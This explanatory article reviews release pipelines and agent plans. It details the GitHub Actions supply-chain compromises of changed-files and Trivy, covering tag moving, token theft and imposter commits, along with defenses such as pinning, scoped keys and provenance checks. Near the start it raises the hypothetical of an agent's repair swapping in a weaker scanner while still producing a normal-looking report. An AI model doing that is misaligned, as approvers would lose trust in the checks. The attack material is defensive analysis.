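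The researchers tested the agent on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping and science experiments, using three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With Mistral-7B, it scored 55.73 on ALFWorld, against 23.72 for the best competing method and 6.57 for ReAct. Removing the repair mechanism lowered the score by 7.72 points on ALFWorld and 6.48 on the science tasks. Even without repair, the agent scored about twice as high as its best competitor on ALFWorld, so most of its advantage there comes from other parts of the design. One of these is a rehearsal, in which the model looks for likely failures before it runs anything. Removing the rehearsal lowered the ALFWorld score by 4.87 points.

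The agent also needed fewer steps than ReAct on the household tasks, 18.36 against 31.42, although parallel branches count as one step. All of these results come from the system's own developers, who tested it with small models in text simulations, where mistakes have no lasting consequences.

For a release, the repair could undermine approval. A repaired check must still produce output in the format of a scan report, but the agent could do that with a weaker scanner. The edges in this system, like those in LLMCompiler's plans, represent only data, so a repair might drop the approval unless the publish step takes it as an input. As with Graph Harness's recovery rules, any step that the repair changes should go back to the reviewer.

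### A checklist for each step

Before approving a plan, the reviewer can ask for a table like this one.

| Step | Side effects | Retry limit | How to undo it | Can the run still stop cleanly afterwards? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fetch | A temporary folder | 3 | Delete the folder | Yes |
| test | A test report, a practice server | 1 | Delete the server | Yes |
| scan | A scan report | 3 after a crash, 0 after a finding | Delete the report | Yes |
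| build | A package in the temporary folder | 1 | Delete the package | Yes |
| approve | A recorded decision | 0 after a refusal | Revoke it before publish starts | Yes |
| publish | A public package | 1, only if a check shows the package is not there | Withdraw it, though copies remain | No |
| notify | Messages to customers | 1 per customer, with an idempotency key | Send a correction | No |

The retry limits are judgements, and another team might choose different ones. The last column matters most. The run can stop cleanly only until minute 17, when the approval ends and publish begins. The engine starts publish at once, so an approver who notices a mistake a few seconds later is too late. A ten-minute wait between the two steps would give the approver time to reconsider, and the release would end at minute 30.

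If the download site supports drafts, a team can also split the publish step in two. The first step uploads the package as a hidden draft, which the agent can check, delete or upload again, and a second, very short step makes it public. The slow upload, where connections are most likely to fail, then happens while the run can still stop cleanly.

If notify sends all 300 messages in one step and fails after 180, a retry starts again from the first customer unless the keys prevent it. If each customer has a separate copy of the step, Step Functions can restart only the copies that failed or stopped. But if the failure occurred because the combined output was too large, Step Functions reruns every copy, so all 300 customers could get a second message.

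The table is only as accurate as the information used to fill it in. For example, the row for build is correct only if the build script writes a package to the temporary folder and nothing else, and the reviewer can confirm that only by reading the script.

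## Checking the code behind each step

A reviewer who opens the build script will probably find that it runs programs that other people wrote. Those people can change the programs after the approval or between runs, and the graph will look the same.

### References to other people's code

GitHub Actions is GitHub's system for automating builds and releases, and its workflows are task graphs that people can review before use. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) explains how they work. A workflow is a text file in the project's repository, the shared store that holds the code and its history. The file defines jobs, which are the nodes of the graph, and a job can run actions. An action is a ready-made program, often from somebody else's repository. Part of the release might look like this, with invented action names:

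```
jobs:
  scan:
    needs: fetch
    steps:
      - uses: example/scan-code@v2
  publish:
    needs: approve
    steps:
      - uses: example/upload@5d1f0c7a9be24e83f6a07c1d92b4e8350fa6c71d
```

The `needs` lines are edges. The `uses` lines name the outside code, and the part after the @ sign selects its version.

The scan job uses the tag `v2`, a label that the maintainers attach to one state of their code. The publish job uses a commit hash, which Git computes from the files and their history, so changed files get a different hash. By default, anyone with write access to a repository can move a tag to another commit (Microsoft, 2026). If someone does, the next run of scan downloads the new code, although the workflow file still contains `v2`.

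The fingerprint that ties an approval to one version of the plan doesn't help here. It covers the text `example/scan-code@v2`, which has not changed.

### The changed-files compromise

In March 2025 an attacker moved the tags of tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists the files a code change touches. According to GitHub's security advisory *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), more than 23,000 repositories used the action. Esler (2025) reported on a security mailing list that all 361 tags pointed to the same malicious commit, and dated the compromise to 16:57 UTC on 14 March.

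The altered code searched the memory of the machine running the job for secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and printed them in the build log, which anyone can read if the project is public. This could happen without any change to the users' workflow files. Staying on an old version did not protect users, since NIST's *CVE-2025-30066 Detail*, the official record of the flaw, lists the tags from v1 to v45.0.7 as affected.

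In *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, Gil, Hahami and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks traced the attack back to the previous November. All times in the table are UTC.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 28 November 2024 | A maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool that finds bugs in Java code, puts a personal access token into a workflow |
| 6 December 2024 | The attacker steals the token by proposing a malicious code change |
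| 7 March 2025 | The cryptocurrency company Coinbase adds changed-files v39 to a workflow in its agentkit project |
| 11 March, 10:52 | The attacker uses the SpotBugs access to steal a token from a maintainer of reviewdog, a set of code review tools |
| 11 March, 18:42 to 20:31 | The v1 tag of reviewdog/action-setup points to altered code |
| 14 March, 15:10 | Coinbase's workflow runs an altered changed-files and leaks a token |
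| 14 March, 16:37 | A Coinbase maintainer removes the workflow |
| 14 March, 16:57 | The attacker moves all the tags of changed-files |

One of the changed-files project's workflows used an action called eslint-changed-files, which in turn used reviewdog/action-setup. When that workflow ran the altered reviewdog code, it leaked a token with permission to write to changed-files. The maintainers could have read their workflow file carefully without seeing reviewdog's name.

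CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, is more cautious and says only that the reviewdog compromise "potentially enabled" the other compromise. Gil and colleagues had a maintainer's help and a later update with more evidence, so their account is probably right.

Maintainers had little chance of noticing that the tags had changed. According to Gil and colleagues, the audit log on GitHub's free plan does not record changes to tags. The security company StepSecurity discovered the attack because its monitoring software flagged an unexpected outgoing connection.

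### How many projects lost secrets

Although 23,000 repositories used the action, far fewer lost anything. Two security companies counted the damage. The Endor Labs figures come from Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories*.

| | GitGuardian | Endor Labs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repositories that referred to the action | about 14,000 | 5,416 |
| Ran it during the attack | 1,104 workflow runs | 614 repositories |
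| Result | 276 runs with signs of the attack | 218 repositories that leaked secrets |

The 218 repositories are about 1 percent of the 23,000 and 4 percent of the 5,416. A workflow could leak something only if it ran after the attacker moved the tags, on a Friday evening, and before they were repaired. Some projects also escaped because they used a commit hash instead of a tag.

These counts are probably too low. GitGuardian worked from public logs, and by the time it looked, the owners had deleted the logs of 256 runs, as the official advice recommended.

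GitGuardian found 603 exposed secrets. Of these, 466 were temporary tokens that GitHub creates for a single job, and the others included keys for Amazon's cloud service and personal access tokens. Only 1 percent of the secrets still worked when GitGuardian tested them. SecurityWeek's *Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed* likewise reports that most of the secrets in the Endor Labs count were short-lived.

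The potential reach was much larger. Gil and colleagues counted 3,047 public projects that depend directly on reviewdog/action-setup, and 159,986 three levels further out. Few leaks were confirmed, perhaps largely because the attacker printed the secrets in public logs, which revealed the attack and made short-lived tokens hard to use before they expired. Neither group of researchers knows why the attacker did this. An attacker who sent the secrets straight to a private server would have been harder to notice.

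### A scanner that still worked

A year later, other attackers did exactly that. Aqua Security's Trivy scans for known security flaws, so it is the kind of program the release's scan step would run. According to GitHub's *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026), on 19 March 2026 an attacker moved 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action and all seven tags of setup-trivy, and published an altered version of the scanner.

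Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes the 204-line start-up script that the attacker put into the action. The first part collected keys and passwords and sent them to the attacker, and the last 99 lines ran the ordinary scan, so users got the report they expected. In the release, the approver would have received a normal scan report at minute 12, with no sign that the scan step had copied every key it could find.

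| Altered item | Online for about | Who got it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 3 hours | Anyone who downloaded this version or "latest" |
| setup-trivy | 4 hours | Anyone who used a tag |
| trivy-action | 12 hours | Anyone who used a tag other than 0.35.0 |
| Trivy images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 10 hours | Anyone who downloaded them or "latest" from Docker Hub |

A team that releases once a week at a random time has a 12/168, or about 7 percent, chance of releasing during a given 12-hour window. A team that scans every code change would almost certainly run a scan during it.

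The Trivy team had known about an earlier break-in since the end of February and replaced its credentials on 1 March. But it did not revoke all the old ones at the same time, and according to GitHub's advisory, the attacker may have used one that still worked to steal the new ones. The attacker returned on 22 March, three days after Aqua Security thought it had contained the attack.

According to Microsoft, the same campaign then reached the code scanner Checkmarx KICS on 23 March, LiteLLM (a library for calling language models) on 24 March, and the command-line program of the password manager Bitwarden in April. The Bitwarden malware searched for tokens for publishing packages and used them to release altered versions of other packages.

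In other attacks, the attackers changed the workflow files themselves. GitGuardian discovered one such attack, GhostAction, in September 2025. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Massive GitHub supply chain attack exposes over 3,300 secrets across 800+ repos*, the attackers took over 327 GitHub accounts and added malicious workflows to 817 repositories. A program that compares each workflow with its approved version would have caught this attack, but not the changed-files and Trivy attacks. A 2026 attack that also involved GitHub workflows was larger, judging by ThaiCERT's *Megalodon Supply Chain Attack Impacts More Than 5,500 GitHub Repositories*.

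### How often workflows use a fixed version

Security advisers recommend pinning, which means putting the full commit hash after the @ sign, but few projects do it. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) examined 382 workflows. The table shows the percentage of workflows with at least one action of each kind, so a workflow can appear in several columns.

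| Language | Workflows | Commit hash (%) | Tag (%) | Branch (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Java | 76 | 15.8 | 84.2 | 5.3 |
| C++ | 84 | 7.1 | 95.2 | 10.7 |
| Python | 222 | 2.7 | 96.4 | 15.8 |
| All | 382 | 6.3 | 93.7 | 12.6 |

A branch fixes the version of the code even less firmly than a tag because it normally moves with every change to the code. At most 6.3 percent of workflows are fully pinned, since the "commit hash" column includes any workflow with at least one pinned action.

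GitGuardian got a higher figure, finding a commit hash in 30 percent of the workflow changes it collected that mention changed-files. The two percentages are hard to compare because GitGuardian counted changes instead of workflows and looked at only one action. Practice may be improving. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) reports a trend towards more precise versions, including commit hashes, but with a lot of room for improvement.

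### What a commit hash leaves open

Pinning would have protected most users of changed-files and Trivy, but it locks only the code that the hash refers to. An action can call other actions by tag, as trivy-action did with setup-trivy until 9 April 2025. A project that had pinned an earlier commit got a safe trivy-action, which then fetched the altered setup-trivy during the four hours it was online. To be sure which code will run, a reviewer has to follow the references until every one is a hash. These references form a second graph that the task graph doesn't show, and for reviewdog it was several levels deep.

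Hashes also leave a gap when an action downloads other code, because the hash covers the download instruction but not the downloaded code. For example, some users of trivy-action had set its version parameter to "latest", which makes the action fetch the newest scanner at run time.

A hash can also refer to code that the maintainers never accepted. Anyone can copy a public repository (a fork) and add commits to the copy, and GitHub makes these commits available under the original repository's name. A reference such as `example/upload@` followed by a hash may therefore lead to a stranger's code. To build the altered Trivy release, the attacker edited the release workflow so that its reference to GitHub's own checkout action led to an imposter commit, which downloaded the malicious source code. A reviewer should check that each hash belongs to a published release of the action, and treat any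 change of hash as a change to the plan.

A pinned action doesn't receive security fixes unless somebody updates the hash. After the changed-files attack, GitHub's advisory said that projects using tags didn't have to change anything, because the maintainers had already repaired the tags. Projects that had pinned the malicious commit had to change their workflow files themselves. Many teams leave updates to a bot that proposes new versions. If the team merges these proposals automatically, a malicious version gets in with the next update. The changed-files project merged such updates automatically, and the attacker slipped the altered code into one of them.

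Waiting a few days before accepting a new version has little downside and would have kept out every altered version in the Trivy table that had a new number. Aqua Security's commercial product, for example, adopts changes from the free scanner only after a delay and a security review, and the company says version 0.69.4 never got into it. The delay has to apply to the hash, because a moved tag points to different code under an old version number.

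Microsoft also recommends a list of approved actions, as do Gil and colleagues. Such a list stops an agent from adding an unknown action to a workflow. It would not have stopped the altered Trivy, because a reasonable team would already have approved Trivy.

### Keys that leave the graph

Suppose the whole release runs on one machine, and the key for the download site is there from the start. If an altered scanner copies the key at minute 2, the attacker can publish a package from another computer at minute 3, without tests or approval. The edge from approve to publish delays the publish step in the graph, but it doesn't stop someone else who has the key.

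The Trivy images that appeared on Docker Hub on 22 March had no matching tag or release on GitHub, because the attacker had uploaded them directly with stolen credentials.

A key should therefore be available only to the step that needs it. For the release, the reviewer could ask for a table like this:

| Step | Outside code | Access it needs | Network it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fetch | Checkout action | Read the source code | The code host and library sites |
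| test | Libraries | None | The practice server |
| scan | Scanner | None | None, if fetch also downloads the list of known flaws |
| build | Compiler, libraries | None | None |
| approve | None | Record a decision | The workflow engine |
| publish | Upload action | Publishing key | The download site |
| notify | Mail tool | Mail key | The mail service |

The three steps that run the most outside code then have no valuable keys to steal. This works only if each step runs on a separate machine or is otherwise well isolated, because the altered changed-files and Trivy actions read other processes' memory.

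The token leaked from Coinbase's workflow could write to everything in its repository. GitHub gives every job a token automatically, and Gil and colleagues note that in older repositories this token can read and write by default unless the workflow file restricts it. An agent that writes a new workflow should state each job's permissions, and a program can reject a workflow that leaves them out.

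The attack on changed-files also depended on tokens that gave access to more than one project. The reviewdog maintainer's token was stored in SpotBugs but also worked for reviewdog. A token limited to SpotBugs would have stopped the attack at that step.

Short-lived tokens also help, but less than GitGuardian's figures suggest. A token that expired when its job ended was nearly useless to anyone who read the logs the next day. But the altered Trivy sent the secrets it stole to the attacker while the job was still running, so a fast attacker could have used such a token. The publish step needs its key regardless, so its code deserves the closest reading.

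### Limiting the network

Limits on outgoing connections stop some attacks that pinning misses. The altered changed-files action fetched a script from a site for sharing code snippets, and that connection led to its detection. If the job had been limited to the addresses it needed, the download would probably have failed. Test, scan and build can run in a hermetic setup without internet access, so no one has to choose which addresses to allow.

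Network limits are weaker for jobs that need GitHub, because attackers can use GitHub too. If the altered Trivy action could not reach the attacker's server, it tried to create a public repository in the victim's account and upload the stolen data there. According to Microsoft, the Bitwarden malware also saved stolen data to GitHub repositories, so the uploads blended in with normal traffic. A filter that checks only the address would allow both. But the Trivy action needed a token with fairly broad rights to create the repository, and the automatic token would not have worked, so it helps to use restricted tokens along with network limits.

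### Signatures and releases that cannot change

Signed provenance is a record of where, how and from which source code a package was built, with a digital signature that others can check. GitHub's advisory explains how to check the signature on an older Trivy version, 0.69.2. The user confirms that the signature came from Aqua Security's account on GitHub's build service, then looks up when it was made. The signature dates from 1 March, before the attack of 19 March.

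The date matters because the attacker produced version 0.69.4 with the project's own release automation, after switching off one of its validation steps. The advisory's list of malicious images includes an entry for a signature on 0.69.4, which may well have been genuine because the altered image came from the project's build service. Provenance would be stronger evidence if the user also compared the source commit it names with the commit the maintainers approved. In the release, the approver could require the package's record to name both the commit that fetch downloaded and the approved version of the workflow.

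Unsigned commit details are easy to fake. For each tag it moved, the attacker copied the author's name, the date and the message from the original commit, so the history looked normal at a glance. Aqua Security found that the copies lacked the GitHub signatures of the originals, and that some commits dated 2021 came directly after one from March 2026. A program can check for both problems.

GitHub also offers immutable releases, whose tags and files are supposed to stay fixed after publication. The Trivy team turned this on in early March 2026. The next release of trivy-action, version 0.35.0, was the only one whose tag the attacker did not move. GitHub's advisory attributes this to the new protection. Aqua Security does too in one place, but in another it says that 0.35.0 already pointed to the commit the attacker started from, so replacing it made little sense and might have drawn attention.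 Because either explanation could account for the unmoved tag, the case is weak evidence for immutable releases.

GitHub's website showed an "Immutable" badge next to the altered tags. Aqua Security suspects that the attacker moved the tags and then deliberately published immutable releases to lock in the malicious code. The maintainers deleted the tags but could not recreate them under the same names, so they published replacements whose names begin with v. A workflow that used `0.34.0` would have failed until somebody changed the reference to `v0.34.0`. The badge means only that a release will not change from now on, so a user who wants to know whether it has changed since the review still needs the hash.

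### Tools that agents call

A tool name in an agent's plan works much like a tag. When LLMCompiler's planner writes `scan($1)`, the plan doesn't determine which version of the scanner will run. The agent's software could add each tool's version and hash to the plan before the review, and refuse to start a step if the installed tool no longer matches. The plan's fingerprint would then cover the tools too. The software would have to make the same check on each command that a model writes during the run, such as one that installs a package.

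The list has to include packages that no step mentions. According to Microsoft, the malicious code in the altered LiteLLM release 1.82.8 ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. An agent with that version installed would have triggered the code by running an ordinary Python test. A project pinned to version 1.82.6, which was safe, would not have received the altered release. The Bitwarden malware also collected the configuration files of AI tools, so a developer's agent settings are another place where keys should not be stored.

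An agent's owner can't hash the code of a tool that runs on somebody else's server, because they never receive it. Many agents use such tools through the Model Context Protocol. The software can store the tool's name, description and expected arguments at approval and stop if any of them changes, but the server's operator can still change the code without changing these. A step that sends data to such a server, or acts through it, therefore depends on trust in the operator. The step's restricted key limits the damage if that trust is misplaced.
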